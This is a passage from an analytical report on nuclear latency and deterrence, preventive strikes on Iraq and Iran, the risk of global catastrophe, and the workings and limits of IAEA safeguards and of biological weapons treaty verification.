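A country's latent capacity might also affect its risk of war before it has any weapon. Fuhrmann and Tkach examined pairs of countries, year by year, from 1945 to 2000, to see how often one started a militarised dispute with the other. Such disputes include threats and displays of force as well as fighting. Mehta and Whitlark's *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017) used a different research design and examined violent disputes, bargaining and sanctions.

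| Outcome for a latent country | Fuhrmann and Tkach | Mehta and Whitlark |
|---|---|---|
| **Becoming a target** | Nearly 40% less likely | No significant effect |
| **Starting a dispute** | 77% more likely, but the effect disappears after allowing for weapons programmes | More likely |
| **US sanctions** | Not tested | More likely |

The 40 per cent reduction is relative, and disputes between any two countries are rare. If the chance in a given year were 1 in 1,000, a 40 per cent reduction would bring it to about 6 in 10,000. Fuhrmann and Tkach call their evidence preliminary and do not claim that latency caused the difference. But Mehta and Whitlark's result does not rule out some deterrence, because violent disputes are even rarer and a moderate effect would be easy to miss.

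The two studies measure different outcomes and use different methods, which probably explains much of their disagreement. Latency might discourage threats and shows of force without stopping an enemy that has already decided to fight. Both studies also estimate average effects across countries as different as the Netherlands and Iraq, and such an average may not describe either country.

### How a country might deter without a weapon

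In *Influence Without Arms*, Fuhrmann (2024) tries to explain why latency sometimes protects a country and sometimes endangers it. He describes three ways a country without nuclear weapons might use its latency to deter others.

A country without nuclear weapons can try to deter an attack by threatening to build a bomb if attacked, though not necessarily to use it. Fuhrmann calls this deterrence by proliferation. In 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm if anyone attacked it. Governments also use the threat of building a bomb to get more help from allies. In *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, Fuhrmann (2025) recounts that Spain gave US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger a study in 1973 showing that it could build a bomb quickly.

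Deterrence by delayed attack is a threat to build a bomb after a war begins and then use it. Nobody thinks Japan has a nuclear weapon, but China and North Korea have to consider that it might build one during a long conflict. Deterrence by doubt relies on an enemy's worry that a country may already have a bomb. In the early 1990s, the CIA thought there was an even chance that North Korea had one or two. That may have made some American officials more cautious when they considered attacking North Korea in 1994.

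All these threats have serious weaknesses. The punishment comes late, so an attacker may hope to win the war or destroy the plants first. Building a bomb would be expensive and lose the defender allies, and using one would harm it far more, so its enemies may not believe the threat. Hinting at a bomb can also provoke an attack.

Fuhrmann therefore expects latency to deter only under certain conditions. Rivals must know that the country has enrichment or reprocessing plants, and the dispute must matter enough to the country to justify building or using a bomb. If the country threatens to build one, its enemy must also believe that it won't do so if the enemy holds back. Otherwise the enemy gains nothing by holding back. But a country that convinces everyone of its restraint can no longer deter enemies by leaving them unsure whether it already has a bomb.

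In *Atomic Leverage*, Volpe (2017) finds a similar tension when countries bargain with the United States. He thinks they do best with moderate nuclear latency and that too much can weaken their position. Fuhrmann thinks being technically closer to a bomb is better, provided the country can still reassure others. They agree that a threat to build a bomb is of little use once others think the country will build one regardless.

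Fuhrmann tested part of his theory on pairs of rival countries from 1946 to 2010, using their votes at the United Nations to measure how similar their foreign policies were. When a country with a restrained programme gained an enrichment or reprocessing plant, the similarity rose by 8 to 12 per cent for at least six years. If the country was racing for a bomb, the similarity fell by 10 to 32 per cent. He also found that restrained latent countries had fewer international crises, while racing for a bomb brought a significant risk of preventive attack.

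UN votes are a weak measure of the risk of war, but the results on crises and attacks are more relevant. Classifying programmes is the harder problem, because researchers can often tell in hindsight whether a government was racing for a bomb, but its rivals had to guess at the time and acted on their guesses.

### Osirak and Iran

Governments rarely carry out preventive attacks, but they consider them more often. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* counts 18 cases between 1942 and 2000 in which a government seriously considered attacking another country's nuclear plants. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Prime Minister Menachem Begin argued that Iraq would otherwise have made several bombs. Iraq's nuclear capacity was large enough to alarm Israel but too small to deter an attack, and its programme depended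 so heavily on this reactor that Israel could hope to stop it with one raid.

The raid also seems to have strengthened Iraq's intent to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had not been firmly committed to one before the attack, and that Saddam Hussein responded by starting a determined secret programme. It began slowly, so Israel may still have gained time, but by 1991 the programme had brought Iraq much closer to a bomb.

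Iran in 2025 was a harder target because it had large enrichment plants, some of them deep underground. In April that year Fuhrmann wrote that Iran was technically well placed to deter an attack, but American and Israeli suspicions about its aims made one more likely. He thought Iran could still deter its enemies if they believed enough of its programme would survive. Israel attacked two months later, and the United States joined in. In April 2026 Rafael Grossi said that most of Iran's highly enriched uranium was probably still at Isfahan, a site both countries had bombed, according to Iran International's *Majority of Iran's highly enriched uranium likely still at Isfahan site* (2026).

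*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (Brewer, 2026) concludes that Iran's ability to build a bomb did not deter major attacks, and that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as its capability grew. Eric Brewer said in *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (Texas National Security Review, 2026) that no country would see Iran as a model to copy.

However, Iran's other defences were weakening at the same time. NUS Middle East Institute's *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence* notes that Hezbollah, Iran's armed ally in Lebanon, had lost many of its leaders and fighters. The fall of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024 had also cut an important route between Iran and Lebanon. These losses made it less risky for Israel to attack, so Iran's nuclear progress cannot fully explain the decline in its security.

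The war that began on 28 February 2026 had several causes. The United States and Israel named destroying Iran's nuclear programme as a key aim, according to Financial Express' *Where is Iran's enriched uranium?*. But the Trump administration had also demanded that Iran cut back its long-range missiles and stop supporting armed groups, as The Indian Express' *The status of Iran's nuclear programme* reports. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, had claimed that Iran was probably a week away from having material for a bomb, but independent experts rejected this. Fear of what Iran might rebuild could still have helped cause the war, even if Iran had little working capacity left.

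Osirak and the June 2025 strikes are good evidence that nuclear latency can provoke a preventive attack when a stronger, hostile country expects it to lead to a bomb. They don't show that latency usually provokes one, and nobody has bombed the enrichment plants in Japan, Brazil or the Netherlands.

The attacks may also have made Iran more likely to want a bomb. *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* (Zimmt, 2026) describes growing calls in Iran to reconsider its policy of stopping just short of one. *Will Iran Get the Bomb?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that threats to Iran's leaders give the country more reason than ever to seek one. Iran has also told the IAEA that inspections cannot resume until the American military threat is lifted, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

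### How far the harm could spread

Whether new nuclear weapons led to a global catastrophe would depend largely on how their owners behaved. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) found that pairs of nuclear-armed countries were significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. Fighting through others may be safer than fighting directly, but each conflict could still escalate.

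The largest estimates of harm from nuclear war come from its effect on food. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) used climate models to estimate the cooling, then calculated how far food production from farms and fisheries would fall. They assumed international food trade would stop.

| War | Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
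|---|---|---|---|---|
| **India and Pakistan, smaller war** | 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| **India and Pakistan, larger war** | 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| **United States and Russia** | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In every row, far more people go without food than die in the explosions and fires. Most of those without food would be in countries that took no part in the war. On these estimates, even two fairly small arsenals could cause a global catastrophe.

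The amount of soot is the most disputed part. Xia and colleagues took their estimates from earlier research rather than simulating the fires. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a nuclear fire in part of Atlanta and found that little soot rose high enough to stay in the atmosphere for long. Critics, including Alan Robock, who worked on the famine study, replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too soon. A team at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory later found that the climate effect depended heavily on the amount of fuel. Fires in dense cities might therefore produce a much larger amount of long-lasting smoke than fires in suburbs.

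The famine figures also leave out some steps people might take to survive, such as growing hardier crops or making emergency foods. They are best read as estimates of what could happen if the soot reached the upper atmosphere and countries adapted badly. If much less soot got that high, the direct deaths would still be horrific, but the famine could be far smaller.

A contagious microbe can spread widely without a large arsenal. If each infected person infects two others, one case leads to more than a thousand new cases in the tenth round of transmission, but the outbreak dies out if each infects only 0.8 others on average.

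Software can spread even faster, but it usually has to disable something people depend on before it can kill them. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world within hours, though most organisations recovered within days. An AI system that attacked power grids or helped to make a pathogen could do much more harm. Such a system could reach many countries by being copied, but that alone does not show how likely it is to cause mass deaths.

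Expert estimates of the overall danger differ widely. In 2022 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) to estimate the risk of catastrophes by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The table gives each group's median estimate.

| Cause | Specialists in that field | Superforecasters |
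|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 12% | 2.1% |
| **Nuclear weapons** | 8% | 4% |
| **Engineered pathogens** | 3% | 0.8% |

Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups' estimates. In a 2024 survey by the same institute, the median specialist gave a 5 per cent chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median superforecaster gave 1 per cent. Specialists know more about the dangers, but people who fear a danger may be more likely to study it. Superforecasters have better records on short-term questions, which may not help much in predicting events that have never happened. The estimates justify taking all three risks seriously, but they do not measure how much of the risk comes from any country's capacity.

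### Whether protection keeps up

The same capacity can prevent disasters, most clearly in biology. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated in 2022 that COVID-19 vaccines had prevented nearly 20 million deaths in their first year of use. Companies could make the vaccines quickly because several countries already had skilled researchers and large factories. But mass vaccination did not begin until about a year after the outbreak started, and many poorer countries waited much longer.

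Better laboratories can save some of that time by detecting diseases earlier, but only if governments are willing to share the findings. In November 2021, scientists in southern Africa identified the Omicron variant of COVID-19 and quickly warned the world. Other governments responded by banning flights from the region, which may have taught some countries that giving an early warning can hurt them.

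AI can find weaknesses in software before attackers do. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 86 per cent of the flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 68 per cent. However, organisations often take months to install repairs, and an attacker may need only one missed flaw. Defenders gain most when they get the new tools first and can fix their systems quickly.

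In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on AI and biology, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent. The estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a team of expert virologists at solving laboratory problems. It fell to 0.4 per cent if there were also safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders. These figures are judgments rather than measurements, but they suggest that these measures could remove most of the added risk if governments and companies adopt them.

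Whether greater capacity raises catastrophic risk therefore depends largely on the kind of capacity a country builds. Vaccine factories and disease monitoring probably reduce the risk, whereas experiments that make viruses more transmissible add a danger that vaccines might not contain. Missile defences could stop some nuclear weapons but not a large attack, so protection against nuclear attack relies mostly on deterrence, which could fail.

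### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that protection will always keep up with new technology. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without knowing what is inside. Most of the balls are helpful or mixed technologies, but one might almost inevitably destroy the civilisation that discovers it. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventing it. He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or a halving of global economic output for more than a decade.

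Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear explosion from glass, metal and a battery. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, some would have done it. In another of his examples, governments gain weapons that give a large advantage to whoever strikes first. A frightened government might then attack even if it would prefer peace.

Bostrom thinks that making such a world safe in general would require much stronger policing and global governance. At the extreme, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs that somebody is preparing a catastrophe. He recognises that this could help a tyrant and does not simply recommend building it. He claims that the hypothesis, if true, would give people a reason to want such powers, but they would have to weigh that reason against the dangers.

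One objection is that nobody knows whether such a technology exists. Nuclear weapons need scarce material, and biological weapons have needed skills that are hard to acquire. Those obstacles were lucky, and a future technology may not have one, but that possibility alone is weak grounds for watching everyone permanently.

The danger of tyranny is a more serious objection. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan warned that a totalitarian world government could last for a very long time, because it would have no foreign rivals to defeat it or show its people another way to live. Surveillance could then cause a lasting catastrophe of its own. Surveillance would also do little to prevent dangerous work by the governments that controlled it. The Soviet Union, for example, watched its citizens closely while running a vast biological weapons programme.

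Bostrom's answer to that problem is stronger global governance, but this would concentrate power even further. Narrower measures offer a better balance for the technologies that exist now. Governments can require companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA, and help make vaccines and software repairs available before the threats they are meant to stop. These measures would not be enough if anyone could build a weapon at home, but the most dangerous work still depends on a limited number of materials, suppliers and facilities that inspectors can check.

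## Nuclear safeguards

Every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material, under a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the agency. The system began as bookkeeping, and it is still much better at checking what a country has declared than at finding what the country has hidden.

### From a declaration to a yearly conclusion

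The country first tells the IAEA how much nuclear material it has, where it is and in what form, and provides the design of each plant. Inspectors then compare the design with the building, partly to look for pipes or doors that would let someone remove material unseen.

The agency then treats each plant, or part of a plant, rather like a bank account. Over a set period, usually about a year:

Missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

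The material balance is rarely exactly zero, even at a plant where nothing has been diverted, because every measurement has some error and small amounts of material stick inside the equipment. At a small plant the discrepancy hardly matters. But a reprocessing plant as large as Japan's at Rokkasho would separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and an error of 1 per cent would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. A yearly balance could not rule out the loss of enough plutonium for several weapons, so at such plants the IAEA calculates balances more often and follows the flow of material with its own instruments.

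Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again. After measuring a container, inspectors close it with a seal that nobody should be able to remove and replace without leaving a trace. Cameras watch the places where someone might move material. Together they preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where the material has been since inspectors last verified it. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

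Inspectors count containers, compare them with the plant's records, weigh some, measure their radiation and send a few samples to a laboratory. They also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, a method called environmental sampling. Enrichment plants leave microscopic particles that are very hard to clean up, and a laboratory can tell from a single particle how highly enriched the uranium was.

In January 2023, swabs from Iran's Fordow plant contained uranium particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, although Iran had declared only 60 per cent. Iran blamed a brief fluctuation during centrifuge adjustments, and the IAEA later said it had no further questions at that stage. The particles were good evidence that enrichment had exceeded the declared level, but they could not show whether this was intentional.

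Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about each country, the most basic being that the nuclear material the country declared stayed in peaceful use. For more than 70 countries, the agency draws the broader conclusion that all nuclear material stayed in peaceful use, which means it also found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

### What random checks can find

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every item, so they choose some at random. Suppose a country has 1,000 drums of uranium and has secretly replaced the contents of 10. Each random check has a 99 per cent chance of picking a genuine drum, so after n checks the chance of having found at least one false drum is:

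1 − 0.99ⁿ

This reaches 90 per cent at about 230 checks. The formula slightly overstates the number needed because it allows for inspectors picking the same drum twice. If they never repeat a drum, 205 checks are enough.

| False drums among 1,000 | Different drums to check for a 90% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| **100** | 22 |
| **10** | 205 |
| **1** | 900 |

A single false drum is very hard to find, but it may not matter much if each drum holds little uranium. The IAEA therefore starts from the significant quantity, the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that it is concerned about. If each drum holds 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235, a country would have to empty ten drums to get that much.

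The country could instead take a tenth of the uranium from each of 100 drums. Inspectors would then be much more likely to pick a drum with uranium missing, but a rough measurement might not detect such a small loss. They therefore test many drums quickly and measure a few precisely.

All these calculations assume that the drum is on the country's list. Inspectors select drums from that list, so they cannot select one in an undeclared building, however many checks they make. Other governments therefore cannot use a detection probability of 90 per cent to judge whether the list is complete.

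### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq's declaration to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was badly incomplete. Inspectors had visited its Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad about twice a year during the 1980s and accounted for the reactor fuel it had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider powers to search the country. That June, inspectors photographed lorries leaving a military site with calutrons, large electromagnetic machines for enriching uranium, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Further searches uncovered work on centrifuges and weapon design. Some of the secret programme had been at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors had not been visiting.

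After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash project to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a bomb. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, but that could have been months later. Wartime bombing ended the project before Iraq extracted the uranium it needed. More frequent inspections of declared material would have helped against this plan but would not have found the calutrons.

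In 1992 the IAEA's board of governors asked countries to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, a rule known as modified Code 3.1. The old rule had normally required the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived at the plant. The board also reaffirmed the agency's right to demand special inspections of undeclared places. When the IAEA demanded one in North Korea in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

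The largest change was the Additional Protocol, which the board approved in 1997. Countries can choose to add this separate agreement to their comprehensive one.

| | Comprehensive agreement alone | With the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| **What the country declares** | Nuclear material and the plants that handle it | Also uranium mines, centrifuge manufacturing, related research and every building on a nuclear site |
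| **Where inspectors normally go** | Mainly agreed points in declared plants | Also other buildings and places, usually at 24 hours' notice |
| **Strongest yearly conclusion** | Declared material stayed in peaceful use | All nuclear material stayed in peaceful use |

Even under the Protocol, inspectors usually need a question or an inconsistency to resolve before they can search outside nuclear sites. Argentina and Brazil, which both enrich uranium, have not adopted the Protocol. Brazil has long objected to taking on new duties while the nuclear powers keep their weapons.

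### Deciding where to look

The state-level approach is the IAEA's method of planning inspections for a whole country, and it works with either kind of agreement. Analysts list the technically plausible routes to a weapon, which they call acquisition paths. A country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant might take used fuel and extract its plutonium in secret, or it might build a hidden enrichment plant. Analysts estimate how long each route would take and choose checks accordingly. Seals and cameras on used fuel help block the first route. For the second, analysts depend more on satellite images, trade records and environmental samples.

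Under the older approach, the amount and type of declared material largely determined how much inspection a country received. Canada, Germany and Japan received a large share of the inspection effort because they had big civilian nuclear industries, while Iraq received very little. Russia and several other countries feared that the new approach would allow the IAEA to choose whom to inspect based on political suspicion. The agency assured them in 2014 that it would plan its work on technical grounds. Their worry is fair, since some of the information about hidden sites comes from rival governments' spies. However, ignoring that information would leave the agency almost as unaware of hidden sites as it was in Iraq, so it would do better to check the information independently before acting on it.

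### Counting weapons that no longer existed

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them, without inspectors present, before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. President F.W. de Klerk revealed this in March 1993. The IAEA had to establish that South Africa had not kept a weapon or enough uranium to make one.

Inspectors began with the plant that had enriched the uranium for South Africa's bombs. Since enrichment takes a known amount of separative work, they could use the plant's records of feed, waste and operation to calculate the most it could have produced. The first calculations did not match South Africa's declaration. After reviewing years of operating records with the plant's staff, the IAEA judged that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made.

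The inspectors also visited the weapons factory, examined surviving parts, interviewed people who had worked on the bombs and watched crews fill in two test shafts in the Kalahari Desert. The government had destroyed the weapon designs and many other documents, but it let the inspectors go wherever they asked. They found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

This was strong evidence but could not be proof, because South Africa's declared stock ran to hundreds of kilograms and an error of a few per cent could have hidden enough for a weapon. The conclusion is convincing because the production records, surviving equipment and staff accounts agreed, and the government helped. Iraq in 2002 and 2003 lacked good records and was not very willing to explain the gaps.

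### Inspections in Iran before the strikes

The 2015 nuclear deal gave inspectors more access in Iran than either the comprehensive agreement or the Additional Protocol normally provides. Instruments measured enrichment levels inside the pipes, and inspectors followed uranium from the mines and centrifuge parts from the workshops. Iran would have needed a second, hidden supply of both to run a secret plant. Most of this monitoring ended in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States left the deal. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1, and it closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors.

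The IAEA still visited the declared enrichment plants. According to its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), it had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that it estimated Iran held in June 2025, and had worked out the rest from operating records. Its knowledge of Iran's declared uranium was therefore very good when it lost access, though it already knew little about Iran's centrifuges.

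A separate dispute concerned old traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared. In November 2024, questions remained about two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program*, which dates the suspicious activity to before 2003. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had failed to cooperate fully over such sites since 2019.

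That same day Iran declared its fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began its attack that day. They have never seen the plant, and the agency does not know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

### The loss of access after June 2025

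The IAEA stopped inspecting when the strikes began and withdrew its staff by the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo in September on procedures for resuming inspections. The IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November. But Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. Iran formally ended the agreement on 20 November 2025, after the board passed a resolution asking for reports on the country's uranium and centrifuges.

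In early February 2026, satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The IAEA asked to go inside, and Iran refused. The vehicles might have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or bringing in supplies, and satellite images could not show which. When the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, the agency stopped its inspections for a second time.

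Inspectors returned to the Bushehr power plant in early June, but Iran gave them no information about or access to its other declared facilities, including ten that the agency had confirmed were unaffected by the June 2025 strikes. On 10 June the board told Iran to account for its uranium and let inspectors verify it.

On 9 September the IAEA board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains that the referral followed from the board's 2025 finding about undeclared locations. The board had not found that Iran had diverted the missing stock. The 2006 referral led to Security Council resolutions that made demands of Iran and later imposed sanctions. The 2015 deal suspended those resolutions, and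 they came back into force in 2025, although Iran, Russia and China reject their return. The Security Council is unlikely to add any measures now because Russia and China can veto them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

By the IAEA's report of 13 November, inspectors had visited Bushehr twice in three months and no other Iranian site. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the agency wrote that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. Grossi asked Iran to consider gradual technical steps towards resuming inspections.

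The IAEA did not report that Iran had taken uranium for a weapon. Its inability to verify that none was diverted is a gap in international control, not evidence of diversion (Libnanews, 2026). Iran might keep inspectors out because it has moved the uranium, because it fears another attack, or because access is one of the few things it can bargain with. As of October, Grossi had seen no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild its bombed plants, although he might not be able to detect a small hidden site.

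Treating the lack of a finding as reassurance would be equally wrong. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Najafi (2026), said the agency had never reported the diversion of even one gram. That is useful evidence about what Iran had declared in the years when inspectors could measure the uranium, but almost none about what has happened to the uranium since June 2025.

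Even full access might not settle the matter quickly. Inspectors would have to find the containers, check their seals and measure their contents. If bombing had burst some of them, inspectors would also need to estimate how much uranium had escaped. An error equal to about 10 per cent of the original stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent could leave enough for one weapon unaccounted for.

### Whether inspections help an attacker

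Iranian officials argue that inspections could guide the next strike. *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, by the Iranian news agency ABNA24, reports their argument that the United States can obtain what inspectors learn and that nothing guarantees it will not use that information to choose targets. The Business Times notes that military action has followed IAEA findings twice since mid-2025. The United States has also offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi answered that his staff would try to protect confidential information.

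Najafi also appeals to treaty law, which allows a country to suspend an obligation when unforeseen events make it impossible to carry out or radically change the circumstances. He says safe access to the bombed plants is "materially impossible" and points out that the IAEA withdrew its inspectors because of the danger. In late November Mohammad Eslami, Iran's nuclear chief, said the agency could not demand inspections under threat of attack while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

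Britain, France, Germany and the United States reply that there is now no technical or nuclear safety reason to keep inspectors out, and that a country cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Farrey (2026), the British diplomat who delivered their September statement, said in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* that the board had already waited more than a year before reporting Iran. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the four governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" in November.

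The fear of targeting is most credible for the surviving uranium and the unvisited Isfahan plant, because an attacker may not know exactly where they are. The Western statements do not really address this fear. Rubble and radiation may no longer stop inspectors, but a safety assessment cannot rule out another air raid, and one of the four governments carried out the last raids. The fear is much less credible for the well-known research reactors in Tehran and Isfahan that the 2025 strikes did not hit, because an attacker already knows where they are and Iran let inspectors into many undamaged sites in autumn 2025.

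The legal argument must meet a strict standard, because the International Court of Justice interpreted both of the rules Najafi cites narrowly in a 1997 case about dams on the Danube. At most, the rules might excuse Iran from opening a particular site while it was dangerous to do so. They would hardly excuse it from reporting in writing what it knows about its own uranium. Such a report would not require anyone to enter a bombed building, although it might still reveal a location.

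Iran could therefore open the undamaged sites first, and the two sides could agree on how to protect any information about where the uranium is. This would rebuild some of the record and let Iran keep most of the secrecy it says it needs, but it would not account for the missing stock. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, but no such agreement appeared close by the end of November.

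### The countries that inspectors barely check

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only of members without nuclear weapons. Its five recognised nuclear powers (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) have voluntary agreements instead. Each decides which civilian plants to offer, and the IAEA, which has little money for this work, inspects only a few of them. The agency's yearly conclusion covers only the material in those plants, not the countries' weapons.

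India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors check only particular plants or materials in those countries. North Korea announced its withdrawal for a second time in 2003 and expelled the last inspectors in 2009. The most thorough inspections therefore apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons and do not cover the arsenals that could cause a global famine.

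Some of this has a practical reason, since inspectors who examined a working warhead might learn how to build one. But the treaty also commits its members to pursue nuclear disarmament in good faith, and it provides no way to check their progress. South Africa's example suggests how hard such checks would be for a large arsenal. When the United States published its plutonium accounts in 1996, its records and measured stock differed by 2.8 tonnes, enough for 350 weapons by the IAEA's measure. Most of that difference probably reflects poor early measurements and records, but an inspector would still struggle to show that nobody had hidden any of the plutonium.

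Members review the treaty roughly every five years. Asia Today reported that the 2026 conference ended in May without an agreed final document. The 2015 and 2022 conferences also ended without one. The treaty and its inspections remain in force, but members have gone 16 years without agreeing on a plan for carrying it out.

The United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces under New START, which limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Inspectors could visit a base at short notice up to 18 times a year and check, for example, how many warheads a chosen missile carried. These visits stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

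Each country can still count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads a missile carries. Both countries have missiles that could carry more warheads than they do now. Either could add hundreds of warheads without building new launchers, and the other would have to rely on its spies to find out.

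## Checking compliance with the ban on biological weapons

The BWC has no inspectors, and any inspectors would struggle to recognise much of what it bans. Article I forbids members to develop, produce or keep microbes and toxins only when they have no peaceful purpose, so a freezer full of anthrax bacteria may be legal. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also defines weapons by purpose, but unlike the BWC it lists chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection.

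Article I also doesn't mention research, so it is unclear when studying how an enemy might attack becomes developing a weapon. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without any live agent, to learn how well it would work. The officials in charge considered this defensive, but others in the US government thought it broke the treaty, and foreign inspectors would have found it at least as hard to judge.

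### Consultation, complaints and declarations

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations under Article V. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft over the island in October 1996. Members met in Geneva to examine the claim. In December, the British chairman reported that they could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was so technical and so much time had passed.

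Under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention, a member can complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation. Russia made the first such complaint in 2022, over laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally, so this procedure is least likely to work against the countries with the largest military programmes.

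Members have also agreed to exchange yearly declarations, although the treaty does not require them. These cover high-containment laboratories, defence research, vaccine plants, unusual outbreaks and past weapons work. CBW Events (2025) reported that members had sent in a record 117 declarations for 2025 by the time of the report, about 62 per cent of the 189 members counted by The Washington Times (2025). Nobody checks whether the declarations are true. The Soviet Union sent them in during the late 1980s while it was hiding a biological weapons programme.

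The treaty's support unit in Geneva has four full-time staff, and funding for one of those posts was agreed only until 2027. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether anyone could check compliance. The group met in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures. Some could work from a distance, such as satellite images, trade data and surveys of scientific publications. Others required inspectors to visit a site, where they might examine equipment, audit records, take samples or interview staff.

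The experts concluded that no single measure could establish whether a country was complying, but that some would be more useful in combination. An auditor might notice, for instance, that a vaccine plant had bought far more supplies than its output required. Interviews and samples could then test the manager's explanation.

Negotiators began work in 1995 on a protocol that would turn such measures into binding rules. Two years later, even the word "verification" was still in square brackets in a draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997). Diplomats put these brackets around wording they have not agreed. By spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had replaced the bracketed wording with his own compromises. Under his text, members would have declared their most relevant sites, including defence laboratories and vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made random visits to some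 of these sites, with two weeks' notice, and could have investigated specific accusations anywhere.

The United States rejected this text in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because a government could do its weapons work at an undeclared site or clean up a declared one before the visitors arrived. He also said that visitors might learn the secrets of American drug companies and defence programmes. The United States was also worried about export controls, which some countries wanted the protocol to restrict.

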